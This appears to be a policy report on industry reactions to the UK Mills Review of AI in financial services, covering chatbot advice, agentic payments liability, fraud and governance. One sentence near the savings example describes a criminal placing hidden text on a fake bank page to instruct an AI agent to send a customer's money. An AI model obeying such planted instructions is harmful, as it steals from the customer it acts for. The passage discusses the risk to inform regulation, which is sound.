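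The polls are harder to reconcile on letting AI choose investments. *Half of investors have used AI for investment advice, finds poll* (Jones, 2026) reports that around six in ten of the investors Opinium questioned would be comfortable with AI choosing where to invest their money. Quilter's figure was 24%, and that was only for a recommendation. Quilter's group included savers as well as investors, and "comfortable" can mean little more than having no objection. Opinium also found that 43% of investors would be likely to use AI when choosing investments. A firm planning a service should probably not rely on any one of these numbers.

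Opinium's polling offers some support for the idea that price keeps people away from advice. In a small group of about 160 investors who had used AI when they first started investing, 43% said they did so because it was free, and 31% felt more comfortable asking AI than a real person. Among all UK adults, 28% said they would use AI to decide where to invest, well below the figure for people who already invest.

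### Goss's test: the same answer every time

Goss set a stricter condition for AI in advice than the other respondents did. He told Portfolio Adviser that it should be based on explainable algorithms in which "a given set of inputs always produces a given set of outputs". The language models behind ChatGPT and similar tools often produce different outputs from the same inputs.

A language model writes its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a saver asks what to do with some cash and, at the word that decides the answer, the model gives "invest" a probability of 70% and "wait" 30%. If she asks three times, the chance of getting the same answer each time is 37% (0.7³ + 0.3³).

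Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70% and 30% become about 84% and 16%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers as they add them. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.6. A supplier that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. If two possible next words are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. Engineers can prevent this on machines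 they control, but an advice firm renting a model usually can't, and it can't always stop the supplier from updating the model.

A customer's phrasing can matter more to a language model than to an adviser. "I'm fine with risk" and "I don't mind ups and downs" mean much the same to an adviser, but may lead a model to make different suggestions.

Firms can get much closer to meeting Goss's condition by splitting the work between a language model and ordinary software with fixed rules. The model talks to the customer and turns the answers into a short form, and the software makes the calculation or recommendation. The Mills Review's glossary calls this combination neuro-symbolic AI.

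Take an invented customer with £20,000 who wants to buy a home in three years and describes himself as fine with risk. The process might run like this:

1. The model asks what the money is for and when he needs it, then fills in the form: £20,000, house deposit, three years, high tolerance for risk.
2. He checks the form and corrects any mistakes.
3. The software applies the firm's rule that money needed within five years stays in cash, whatever the customer's attitude to risk.
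4. It calculates that £20,000 at 4% interest a year would grow to £22,497 in three years.
5. The model explains the result in plain English, using the software's figures without recalculating them.
6. The firm stores the form, the rule and the version of the software.

The explanation may vary between conversations, but the recommendation and the £22,497 will stay the same as long as the form and the rules do. If he complains two years later, the firm can rerun the case and see which rule produced the result. A model working alone might have given too much weight to "fine with risk" and suggested shares, and a 20% fall would have cut his deposit to £16,000.

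Targeted support should suit this arrangement well, since the model would only need to help identify a customer's group and explain the firm's suggestion for that group.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong. If the firm enters an old tax rate, every customer gets the same wrong figure. Goss's standard is also stricter than the one clients apply to human advisers, since two good advisers may recommend different funds to the same person. The standard suits his company, Dynamic Planner, which is known for software that profiles how much risk a client can take. Its paper *The Mills Review and the future of Advice-grade AI* also markets AI meeting summaries, which advisers can review and edit. A summary is unlikely to come out the same twice, so here the company relies more on human checking than on repeatability.

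### Davies's doubt about chatbots

Greg Davies, head of behavioural finance at Oxford Risk, was the most sceptical of the group about what AI can do for the advice gap. *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* (Brearley, 2026) quotes him as saying that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close it. He thinks AI improves results only when it starts from a real understanding of the client, and that firms will need "auditable suitability logic", insight into behaviour and clear limits on what AI may do.

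Suitability logic is the reasoning that connects a client's circumstances to a recommendation. It is auditable if someone else can follow it afterwards and find any mistakes. The fixed rule about house deposits would be auditable if the firm had kept the form.

But the rule works only because the model's inputs included when the customer needed his money. If they had covered only his attitude to risk, the software would have recommended shares every time and kept a perfect record of how it reached that recommendation. It would have met Goss's condition but not Davies's. Understanding the client also includes predicting how he will behave. Someone who says he is comfortable with risk may sell everything after the first bad month, and a good adviser tries to find that out beforehand.

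Davies offered no figures, and Oxford Risk sells wealth managers the kind of behavioural insight he recommends. The PensionBee test still supports his argument, because many of the potentially harmful answers were broadly accurate but omitted something the saver needed to know.

He is less convincing about simple problems. Suppose a woman has £3,000 in savings at 4% and owes £3,000 on a credit card at 24%. Even with almost no information about her, a chatbot can point out that the debt costs her about £600 a year more than her savings earn. She should probably keep some cash for emergencies, but the general answer is still useful. She would be unlikely to pay an adviser for it, and without a chatbot, people like her would often get no help.

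Investors don't seem to be asking for the personalisation Davies wants. According to Opinium, it came last among the things that would increase their trust in AI, while evidence of accuracy came first, at 28%. Investors may be underrating personalisation, because general information, however accurate, won't show that a customer is about to invest his house deposit.

John Allan, who runs innovation and operations at the Investment Association, was more interested in how firms would put the review into practice. (Portfolio Adviser spells his name Allen.) In the association's *IA comment on The Mills Review* (2026), he offers to work with the FCA on turning the proposals into "practical expectations and tools". As an example, he says rules on disclosure and fairness will need to work throughout an AI-driven customer journey as well as on a firm's website. A fund manager can put a risk warning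 beside a fund's past returns, but a chatbot may repeat the returns and drop the warning.

Allan also refers to the FCA's "commitment" to secure the regulatory perimeter, expand its AI Lab and develop AI tools for supervision, though in July these were only proposals to its board. Moneybox, a savings and investment app, and PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, also focused on the perimeter, where both want fair treatment for regulated firms.

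### The free public service that Mills proposed

Mills's seventh recommendation, a free AI-enabled service, is meant to help people who can't or won't pay for advice. He suggests it could cover pensions and savings guidance, routes into debt advice, complaints and compensation, and how to spot fraud.

He argues that the best AI models may increasingly sit behind a subscription, or inside services that earn money by steering customers towards particular products, so the people who most need help with money may be the least able to get good help. Saturn's test gives this some support, since free models failed more often than paid ones. The Financial Inclusion Commission, which campaigns for wider access to financial services, had raised a related concern before the review. Its *Impact on AI on Retail Financial Services, Roundtable for Mills Review* says that gaps in access affect vulnerable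 consumers most, and that AI tools acting in the consumer's interest could help.

Mills leaves the design open. The partners could combine existing services behind one interface, commission an outside company, or let the industry run the service under public-interest governance. He also raises the possibility of a "sovereign-style" model built on trusted sources of financial information. The Money and Pensions Service, the public body behind the free MoneyHelper guidance site, might run it day to day, with the FCA as convenor and sponsor. Participants would include the Treasury, the Financial Ombudsman Service, regulated firms and debt charities.

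He admits that their incentives may not align, and he sets no budget. Someone would have to pay for the models, keep tax rates and allowances up to date, and decide what happens when the service gives a wrong answer. A wrong answer from a free chatbot with a public body's name on it could do more damage than one from ChatGPT, because people would have better reason to believe it.

The service would also fill only part of the advice gap. It could explain the difference between cash and shares to the man saving for a house, and might ask him when he needs the money. But it would offer only guidance, so it would not tell him which account or fund to choose. He would still need an adviser for that or, for some decisions, a firm offering targeted support.

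No investment or advice firm appears to have responded publicly to this recommendation. Hunt, Christopher, Goss, Davies and Allan do not mention it in their July statements, and Allan names three other proposals as especially important. A mallowstreet news report on the review mentions the service but includes no industry reaction. Firms may have thought the recommendation too vague to discuss. They also have reason to be wary, since they could have to help fund a free service that competes with their own.

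## Banks, payments and technology firms on liability, vulnerable customers and fraud

Payments and technology companies focused more than the advice firms on AI that acts for customers and what happens when it fails. In July, the trade publication Retail Banker International collected their reactions to the Mills Review, along with comments from consultants and lawyers on AI governance and large technology companies. It quoted no bank representatives. Most of those quoted welcomed the review but thought firms still lacked guidance on the Consumer Duty, clear rules on liability, adequate fraud defences or modern computer systems.

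### Towner on vulnerable customers

James Towner is chief growth officer at ArvatoConnect, which provides outsourced customer service and the technology for it. He accepts that the Consumer Duty should apply to AI, but says good outcomes become harder to prove as AI makes more of the decisions. He argues that telling firms to follow the Duty could give them responsibility "while setting them an impossible task" unless the FCA explains what evidence it wants.

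ArvatoConnect surveyed 1,000 senior decision-makers at UK banks, insurers, fintechs, building societies and credit providers. *Financial services AI rollouts risk leaving vulnerable customers behind, leaders warn* (Willing, 2026) reported the results on 2 June, so the respondents had not seen the Mills Review. According to *Vulnerable People Trapped in ‘AI Doom loops’*, 77% thought their own AI strategy risked harming vulnerable customers. Only 27% tested AI with scenarios involving such customers, and 29% included a way to reach a human.

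The 77% is less alarming than it sounds because it seems to include everyone who saw more than a little risk in their approach. The other 23% saw little or none. Only 28% called the risk high.

Other answers support Towner better. About a third of leaders did not know how to test an AI tool for vulnerable customers before launch, and a similar share did not know who should be accountable for the results. Unclear rules had led 85% of firms to delay AI projects or consider delaying them. But 88% had increased their use of AI in dealing with customers over the previous year, so the uncertainty can't have held most of them back much.

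ArvatoConnect also asked financially vulnerable customers about contacting their providers. Of all those asked, including people who had not recently tried, 15% could not reach a human and 35% did so only after significant effort. Among those who had recently tried, about one in five could not reach a human.

ArvatoConnect stands to gain if banks spend more on customer service, but a trade body found a similar problem. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) reports that vulnerable customers use digital banking about as much as other people, but are more than three times as likely to leave a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool didn't work for them.

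Mills shares much of Towner's concern. He notes that 11% of AI users already pay for a tool themselves, which adds to his worry that the best help will go to people who can afford it. He also wants firms to keep other routes open for customers who can't or won't use AI. He offers little on guidance beyond the promised examples of good and poor practice and a suggestion that the FCA consider AI in any future work on its vulnerable-customer guidance.

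"Impossible" is too strong for most of the AI that firms use with customers today. Suppose a bank finds that 10% of all customers give up on its chatbot before solving their problem, but 30% of recently bereaved customers do. The bank can tell without the FCA's help that something is wrong and that it should make a human easier to reach. Guidance would help more once the bank had narrowed the gap to, say, three percentage points and wanted to know whether that was good enough.

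Towner's argument is stronger for an AI agent that acts all year without consulting the customer. Mills accepts that one-time consent may not be enough then, and that the customer may lose money before noticing.

### Banymandhub on who pays

Emma Banymandhub, chief executive of the Payments Association, says online merchants are adopting AI-led purchasing faster than the question of who is liable for it is being settled. She cites the association's survey, in which 58% of UK online merchants believed AI agents had already bought from them, but only 41% were confident in the liability frameworks.

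The association surveyed only 100 senior finance, payments and risk leaders at online retailers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*. Even if they were a random sample of merchants, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower than 58%.

Both of Banymandhub's figures also look different in the full results. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* splits the 58% into 27% who were sure agents had bought from them and 31% who only suspected it. It also says none of the new payment systems designed for agents had handled meaningful volumes in the UK. An agent could still have used an ordinary checkout with a customer's saved card, but merchants have no standard way to recognise agents.

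The 41% counts only merchants who were "very confident". Another 37% were somewhat confident, so nearly four in five had at least some confidence.

That confidence may be misplaced. The association asked who should pay if a customer told an agent only to research a purchase but it spent £2,000. Among respondents, 24% said it depended on the circumstances and contracts, and 21% would share the cost between several parties. Another 18% chose the AI company, 15% the payment provider, 13% the customer and 9% the merchant. The question is unsettled in UK law, so this disagreement supports Banymandhub's complaint better than the headline figures do.

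The law firm Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (August 2026) also concludes that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. The roundtable left open how to divide responsibility between the layers of a payment, such as the customer's digital wallet and the customer's instructions.

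Private companies can fill some of the gap by contract. In April, American Express promised to protect eligible US cardholders from errors by AI agents registered with it. In the UK, Barclays, HSBC UK, Nationwide and Revolut are taking part in tests of Visa's system for agent payments, according to the Payments Association.

Mills agrees that liability matters, partly because a bank without clear rules on who bears a loss will probably ask the customer to confirm every step, which defeats much of the purpose of having an AI agent. He doesn't say who should pay, leaving that to the work he proposes in his fifth recommendation.

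### Recommendation 5 and its four options

Recommendation 5 asks the FCA to consider leading the development of a trusted framework for AI agents in financial services. The framework would cover three main things:

- **Authority:** the customer gives the agent a mandate that other firms can check. It sets out what the agent may do, within what limits, and how she can withdraw her permission.
- **Identity:** a firm can tell which agent it is dealing with and which customer the agent acts for.
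- **Accountability:** firms know how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply, what records to keep, and when to step in if an agent goes beyond its limits.

Mills wants to build on existing rules rather than create a new regime. Stephenson Harwood's *Agentic Finance, the FCA, and a Brave New World* (2026) says this is unlikely to be enough and predicts that AI will require a "more radical adaptation" of the regulatory framework than extra guidance.

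Mills gives the FCA four ways to proceed:

1. Write a protocol that firms must follow when they build financial agents.
2. Develop standards for agents within Open Finance.
3. Agree principles with regulators in other countries.
4. Create a protocol for the whole economy with other UK regulators.

Mills recommends the second option. Open Banking already lets people share bank account data with other firms and make payments through them. Open Finance would extend data sharing to savings, investments, pensions and insurance, so an agent could compare products across all of them. The FCA also has a plan for Open Finance under way. Mills thinks the fourth option could bring the largest benefits but may exceed the FCA's powers or capacity.

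His preference is weaker than the label suggests. He concludes that the first two options are the most viable, and that the FCA could pursue them together or one after the other. The drawback of the second is that people may be using agents for savings and insurance before Open Finance is ready.

Delay is risky because companies are already writing their own standards. The Payments Association lists rival systems from American Express, Mastercard, UnionPay, Visa, Stripe, Coinbase, Google and OpenAI. When it asked merchants what was stopping them from preparing for AI agents, 39% said they were unsure which technical standards to adopt, the most common answer. Mills warns that incompatible private standards tend to favour large firms, and that a customer's protection would then depend on each platform's rules. The FCA could reduce this risk by agreeing basic rules on identity and mandates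 first and fitting them into Open Finance later.

Innovate Finance, the trade body for UK fintech companies, supports the idea behind Mills's preferred option. Its chief strategy officer, Adam Jackson, says open finance can be a foundation for widespread use of agentic AI if it keeps consumers' trust. Some banks are warier of sharing data. Mills notes that the French bank Crédit Mutuel called the EU's equivalent plan a Trojan horse for large technology companies, which could use customers' data to move further into finance. The technology trade body techUK says in its response to the review, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI impact on retail financial services*, that one of its working groups is studying the opportunities and risks of open finance.

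### An invented example: savings in the wrong account

Suppose the woman in the autonomy spectrum example keeps her £10,000 at Bank A. She tells an AI agent to find a better rate within the same limits, leaving £1,000 where it is and locking nothing up for more than a year.

The agent finds an account at Bank B that pays 4.5%. The web page advertises a "12-month bonus", which the agent mistakes for the account's term. The account runs for two years and allows no withdrawals. The agent opens it in her name and moves £9,000 into it.

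A year later she needs £6,000 to repair her roof. She borrows it for the remaining year at 12%, which costs £720. The £6,000 stuck at Bank B earns £270 over the same period, so the mistake has cost her £450.

Her instruction was clear, but only the agent's operator had a record of it, so neither bank could see the one-year limit. Mills says the UK has no standard way for a customer to give an agent limited authority over a range of financial tasks, or for a firm to check that authority.

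Bank B also had little way of knowing who was applying. The UK has no register of companies that operate AI agents, and no definition of an agent's identity. If the agent used her personal details and filled in the ordinary application form, Bank B would have a record of a customer reading and accepting the terms.

The payment is harder to classify. UK rules generally require two of three kinds of proof before a bank sends money online: something the customer knows, something she has, or something she is, such as a fingerprint. An agent can't supply a fingerprint. If Bank A asked her to approve the transfer on her phone, she might have seen only that £9,000 was going to an account in her own name and tapped "yes". She would have authorised the payment without learning about the two-year term.

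If the agent made the payment using permission she had given earlier, it is less clear whether she authorised it. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests regulators might separate the question of whether the customer gave the agent authority to act from whether each transaction stayed within her limits. Here the agent had authority, but the payment exceeded her limits. A payment provider generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, but it seems harsh to make Bank A do so when it couldn't see the limit.

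When she complains, each company has something to say in its defence.

| Company | Why she might blame it | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Its agent broke her one-year limit | Bank B's page was confusing, and its own terms told her to check |
| The developer of the AI model | Its model misread the page | It had no contract with her |
| Bank A | It sent the money | It received a valid instruction and couldn't see her limits |
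| Bank B | Its page was confusing | Its terms stated the two-year period |

She could complain to both banks and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the agent's operator is unregulated, she probably couldn't take it to the ombudsman, although it made the most obvious mistake. She might have a claim under general consumer law, which the UK's competition regulator says applies to AI agents, but she would have to pursue the £450 herself. The operator's regulatory status could depend on how the agent moved the money. Ashurst, a law firm, asks whether a company whose agent starts payments between bank accounts needs authorisation as a payment initiation service.

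Recommendation 5 could prevent this mistake. If Bank B received a mandate with a 12-month maximum in a standard format, its software could reject the application automatically. Good records would also show which company misread what. They wouldn't establish who owes her the £450, so the FCA would still have to settle liability or ask government to do so.

A criminal could exploit the same weakness by setting up a fake Bank B page with hidden text that instructs the agent to send them the £9,000. Payment providers must reimburse many people who are tricked into sending money to criminals. Pinsent Masons thinks regulators will probably need to extend this reimbursement scheme to cases where criminals trick an agent, and decide when the agent's developer should pay.

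### Mistry on synthetic identities

Bharat Mistry is field chief technology officer at TrendAI, which sells cybersecurity software to businesses. He thinks UK financial firms are unprepared for AI-enabled fraud because they designed most of their checks to catch human impostors. He says AI can now beat voice callbacks, video checks that a customer is really present, and one-off identity document checks.

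His main criticism is that the review "doesn't fully reckon with" synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals combine real and false details to invent a person, for example by attaching a real National Insurance number to a made-up name. AI makes the supporting documents and history easier to fake.

A fraudster using a synthetic identity might open an account, repay small loans for a year, then borrow £15,000 and disappear. The lender may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt, since there is no impersonated customer to report the fraud.

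Mistry is partly right about the review. Mills mentions synthetic identities several times in his chapter on financial crime, as one of the techniques that make fraud cheaper and harder to spot. He also shows them in a diagram as something that will make firms less sure of their information sources. But he doesn't explain how the fraud works, estimate its size or give it a section of its own.

Mills and Mistry are much closer on the remedy. Mistry wants firms to share warning signs of fraud and to test their AI against AI attacks. Mills also wants firms, regulators and other partners to collect and share a minimum set of warning signs in a consistent format. If three lenders each see the same National Insurance number with a different name, none of them has reason to worry until they compare records. Mills acknowledges that uncertainty about which data firms may lawfully share can slow this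 sharing. techUK says its fraud working group is already bringing financial and technology companies together to work on such problems.

Synthetic identities also threaten the framework in recommendation 5. A bank could confirm an agent's identity, check its mandate and keep a perfect record of its actions even though the customer it acts for doesn't exist. Mills therefore wants to link each agent's identity to a verified human one. The FCA can't do this alone, because digital identity for individuals is outside its remit. Mistry offered no figures on how common the fraud is, and his company has an interest in persuading firms that their current defences are weak.

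### SaaScada on old banking systems

SaaScada sells core banking software, which records a bank's accounts and transactions. Its co-founder and president, Steve Round, compares running AI on old systems to "racing an Aston Martin over cobblestones". Paul Payne, its chief technology officer, says banks should improve their infrastructure and automate manual processes before adding agentic AI. Neither offers evidence, and banks that followed their advice would buy the kind of product SaaScada sells before buying AI.

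The review partly supports them. Mills cites the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, which calls data quality the biggest barrier to wider use of AI in financial services. He also thinks new firms built around AI may have an advantage because they can avoid the limits of older technology.

How much an old core system matters depends on what the AI does. A bank can use AI to summarise complaints or draft code without replacing the system that holds its accounts. But when AI moves money, an out-of-date balance can lead to mistakes. Suppose an agent must keep £1,000 in a current account that shows a balance of £1,400, but the bank's system won't deduct a £600 card payment until that night. If the agent moves £400 to savings, the account will hold only £400 the next morning.

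So SaaScada's order makes sense for agents that move money, but not for every use of AI. It may also be partly backwards, since banks might use AI to help replace the old systems. Mills expects AI to do more of the work of maintaining and restructuring software.

### Infrastructure providers and the option an AI recommends

OpenPayd, which provides accounts and payment services that other businesses build into their own products, wants more recognition for infrastructure providers like itself. A spokesperson said much of the responsibility for keeping payments by AI agents safe would fall on these providers, because they build the controls for identity, authorisation and fraud detection. The company also wants any new rules to let banks, fintechs, payment providers and digital asset businesses compete fairly.

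Mills covers payments infrastructure but gives more attention to the large card networks and technology companies than to firms like OpenPayd. Infrastructure providers could stop some mistakes but not others. In the savings example, a provider could have blocked a transfer that left less than £1,000 at Bank A if it had known about that limit, but it would have had no reason to know that the new account lasted two years. OpenPayd spoke of responsibility for building controls, which is a smaller commitment than agreeing to pay when they fail.

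San Nakra-Shah, managing partner and co-founder of ChilliMint Europe, focuses on how AI will change competition. Banks, insurers and lenders have spent years designing websites to win customers' attention. Nakra-Shah expects them to compete to become "the option an AI recommends", which means thinking about how software interprets and compares their products.

Mills expects much the same. Firms may make their products easier for agents to read, but they may also pay for prominence or sign exclusive deals with AI companies. A customer could then believe that her agent had searched the whole market when it had looked at only a few providers. In the Payments Association's survey, 40% of large merchants named whether agents will find them as one of their top three concerns, compared with 12% of small and medium-sized ones.

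Nakra-Shah, who worked on the introduction of contactless cards at Barclays, thinks people will get used to AI as they did to contactless, as convenience overcomes their early fears. The comparison works better for groceries than for savings. Contactless payments began in the UK with a £10 limit, so an early mistake couldn't cost much. Worldpay, a payments company, found in research cited by the Payments Association that shoppers in seven countries were most open to letting AI agents make routine purchases under $100. Few would delegate purchases above $1,000 or financial decisions. Banymandhub similarly distinguishes the weekly shop from choosing investments.

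Competition for agents' recommendations could still help savers if agents skipped accounts whose terms they couldn't read, because Bank B would then have a good reason to state the two-year term plainly. But if agents ranked accounts by headline rate alone, Bank B would have a better reason to advertise the bonus.

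## Chris Davies and the case for AI governance to match innovation

A week after the Mills Review came out, Chris Davies argued in Professional Adviser that firms must improve their AI governance as quickly as they adopt AI. AI governance means the structures, policies and controls with which a firm directs its AI, monitors it and accounts for what it does. His article of 13 July, *AI innovation must be matched by AI governance*, appeared above a line warning that governance "can no longer be treated as an afterthought". (Chris Davies is not the Greg Davies of Oxford Risk who doubted that chatbots would close the advice gap.)

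Davies founded and runs Model Office, which sells compliance software to financial advice firms. He is a former adviser with 30 years in financial services, according to his speaker profile for Professional Adviser, and he launched the software in 2018 so that firms could audit themselves and automate some compliance work. Model Office also sells an AI tool that reviews client files. Davies told IFA Magazine that it would let firms check "all files, not just a small selection". The company developed the tool after taking part in a testing programme at the FCA's AI Lab, according to Mortgage Soup's *Model Office launches AI-powered client file review system*. Davies therefore gains if advice firms spend more on governance, and his company has used the AI Lab, which Mills wants to expand.

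Davies, who attended the review's launch, thinks Mills was right to ask how firms can innovate faster while keeping consumers' trust and effective supervision, rather than whether they should adopt AI. Firms are building AI into the whole customer journey, so he no longer sees it as simply a way to save time.

This argument follows the review closely. Mills expects leading firms to have AI in almost every part of their business by 2030. He calls governance a core capability, and says monitoring, clear permissions and good records are conditions for using AI in a regulated business rather than extra safeguards. He also thinks firms with strong controls will be able to adopt AI more confidently, so better governance need not slow them down.

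Davies (2026) went further in August, arguing in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary* that regtech, software that helps firms comply with regulation, needs to become the "AI guardrail". Mills does not claim this for regtech. His closest remark is that assurance tools could help senior managers take reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

Few people in the industry would argue for weak governance. The harder questions are which controls a firm needs, how it can tell whether they work, and whether a small advice firm can afford them.

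### What recommendation 3 would ask of firms

Mills's third recommendation is mostly about these controls. He asks the FCA to set firmer expectations about how firms test AI and prove that they control it, and also to track firms' use of autonomous AI and clarify the existing rules.

Firms would have to keep testing AI after launch. Mills thinks they can't learn enough about modern AI from a check at launch, because suppliers keep changing their models and the same question can produce different answers. Banks already check their models under formal "model risk management" rules, while smaller firms tend to rely on ordinary risk and compliance processes.

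Firms would also need to detect drift, a gradual or sudden change in how well a system performs. Jaywing, a risk consultancy, warns that a supplier can update a model overnight and make the firm's earlier checks out of date. Drift can also happen without any change to the model. If a tax allowance changes on 6 April and an AI tool still uses the old figure, its reports will be wrong from that morning.

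An advice firm could check its AI tool for drift by keeping 100 old client cases, each with a list of the facts and warnings its report should contain. The firm would run the cases through the tool after every update and at the start of every tax year. If 97 reports passed in March but only 91 pass in May, the firm could look at the new failures and stop using the tool for similar cases until it understands what went wrong. It would need to run each case a few times, since some of the difference could be chance.

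Proving good outcomes is harder, because a client may not understand the advice even when a complete file can show that the adviser followed the right process. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* advises boards to ask how their firm knows its AI is working as intended, and how it will know when it isn't. To check clients' understanding, the firm might phone 30 of them a month after the advice and ask them to explain the main risk of what they bought. It could then compare the answers of clients who received AI-drafted reports with those of clients whose adviser wrote the report.

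In *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, Manchanda and Lovegrove similarly want firms to build good customer journeys into their governance from the start. The phone calls would partly address James Towner's complaint that firms don't know what evidence the FCA wants, though firms still wouldn't know what share of clients needs to understand.

Evidence of this kind also addresses a problem Jaywing raises. When AI acts with little human involvement, the system that makes a decision may also produce the evidence that the decision was fair. A call to the client, a complaint or a human reading the file gives the firm evidence from outside that system.

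Finally, the firm must decide what the person overseeing its AI should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge. Mills writes that it will not be enough for firms to say that a person remains "in the loop", a point the law firm CMS also picks out in *FCA sets out vision for AI-enabled financial services by 2030*.

### An invented example: 500 suitability reports

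Suppose an advice firm uses AI to draft 500 suitability reports a year, and 3% of them, or 15, contain a serious fault. A report might leave out a guarantee that the client would lose, or give the wrong exit charge. (PensionBee's experts judged 11% of chatbots' pension answers potentially harmful, but those chatbots had no client file to work from.)

A reviewer who reads every report and catches 80% of the faults will find 12 faulty reports and let three through. If she reads a random 10%, her 50 reports will contain one or two faulty ones on average, so she will catch about one and let 14 through. She also has a better than one in four chance of finding nothing wrong all year, in which case the firm may conclude that the tool is working perfectly.

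Both firms could truthfully say that a human reviews their AI's work.

Reading every report takes about 167 hours a year at 20 minutes each, compared with 17 hours for the sample. If the AI saves an hour of drafting per report, full review uses up a third of that saving. At £60 an hour, the firm pays an extra £9,000 to catch about 11 more faults, or roughly £830 each. That is cheap if the fault would have cost a client a guarantee worth £28,600, as in the earlier pension example, but expensive if the fault is a wrong date.

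So the firm might do better to choose which reports to read. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes a "risk-tiered" model, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger human controls for high-value actions. Suppose 100 of the reports recommend something hard to undo, such as a pension transfer, and contain nine of the 15 faults. The reviewer could read all 100 and a tenth of the rest.

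Suppose instead that software like Davies's scans all 500 reports, flags 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The reviewer then reads only the 35 or so that it flags.

| Method | Reports read | Hours a year | Faulty reports that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 500 | 167 | 3 |
| Random 10% | 50 | 17 | 14 |
| All hard-to-undo cases, 10% of the rest | 140 | 47 | 7 |
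| Checking software, then read what it flags | 35 | 12 | 7 |

On these numbers, Davies has a good argument against small random samples. Checking every file with software would halve the number of faulty reports that reach clients, and the reviewer would spend less time reading than she does now. The third method takes longer than the software but protects clients better in cases where mistakes are hard to undo. About two of the seven faults it misses would be in those cases, compared with about four for the software if its errors fall evenly.

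The 70% is a guess, however, and the result depends on it. Mortgage Soup describes Model Office's tool as checking how firms name and tag documents and whether they comply with FCA rules. Finding a missing document is easier than spotting an unsuitable recommendation. A checking tool may also make the same mistakes as the drafting tool, particularly if both rely on the same underlying model. If both use an outdated allowance, the checker will pass every report that gets it wrong. A firm could test the checker cheaply by planting 20 known faults in old files and counting how many it finds.

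The reviewer's 80% success rate may be optimistic too. She reads more than 30 good reports for every faulty one, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. If the rate fell to 50%, seven or eight faulty reports would get through even though she read everything. Mills's glossary includes "cognitive erosion", a decline in people's knowledge and judgement as they come to depend on AI. Advisers who have never written a suitability report may be worse at spotting what is missing from one.

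Mills puts AI-drafted suitability letters at the operator stage, where he thinks the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well. The letters belong at that stage if an adviser reads each draft closely. But a firm that checks a 10% sample and lets its advisers send the rest without reading them properly has moved much closer to the observer stage, without changing its software and perhaps without anyone deciding to.

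### Senior managers and suppliers' models

Someone at the firm has to answer for those reports. Before the review, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard pointed out that the Senior Managers Regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm must decide who is responsible. A firm could choose its head of technology, its head of compliance or the manager of each team that uses AI. If it doesn't make this clear, the head of technology may assume that compliance staff are checking the reports, while the head of compliance assumes that technology staff tested the tool.

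Mills thinks a gap in accountability could open at the approver and observer stages unless the FCA gives guidance. The regulator might struggle to identify who was responsible for an AI decision, or the responsible person might have had no real control over it. Responsibility can't pass to the software, because AI systems have no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute them. Bharat Mistry of TrendAI told Retail Banker International that firms need someone senior who is accountable instead of blaming "the algorithm".

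The regime may also discourage recklessness. Mills suggests that, in a race to adopt AI, some firms might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. A manager who could lose her own career has more reason to slow down.

What counts as reasonable steps is least clear when a supplier controls the model. Mills doesn't define them, but his recommendation suggests what the manager in charge of the 500 reports could do:

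1. Before buying the tool, ask the supplier which model it uses, how it tests changes and what it will tell customers about them.
2. Try to get advance notice of updates, or the right to stay on the old version for a month.
3. Run the 100 test cases after every update.
4. Decide in advance what fault rate would make the firm stop using the tool.
5. Make sure advisers can still write reports without it.
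6. Record each decision and the reason for it.

A large bank may be able to negotiate the second step, but a firm with six advisers probably can't. Its manager still decides whether reports go out unread, so if a supplier gives no notice of updates, the firm could reasonably read more reports before sending them.

Jaywing objects that the review leaves lenders "carrying the risk for technology they do not control", since the FCA doesn't regulate the companies that train the models. This is a fair complaint, but the customer has even less control because she didn't choose the supplier. The lender could have chosen another or asked for compensation terms, and holding it responsible gives it a reason to do so. This argument is weaker if every supplier offers the same terms and refuses to change them, which is a real possibility since firms told Mills they depend on a few American models. The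 lender would then pay for mistakes it could in practice prevent only by not using the technology.

Banks have more detailed rules than advice firms, but these leave gaps too. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the banking regulator's statement on model risk predates the widespread use of generative AI and doesn't address all its risks. By November, the FCA had published its findings on good practice, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they shed little light on what the FCA expects (Rundle, 2026, *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*).

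### Recommendation 6: supervisors with AI tools

Mills wants the FCA to use AI as well. At present, a firm works out what the rules require, gathers evidence and sends it in, and a supervisor reads it and asks questions. Under his sixth recommendation, AI agents would sort what firms submit, test it against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for more information and track unresolved problems. Mills calls this an "agentic supervisory model".

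He would stop at the approver stage, where AI could prepare a request or a finding but a human supervisor would approve it and make any decision to intervene. The FCA would also have to meet the standards it sets for firms, such as being able to explain and audit what its AI does.

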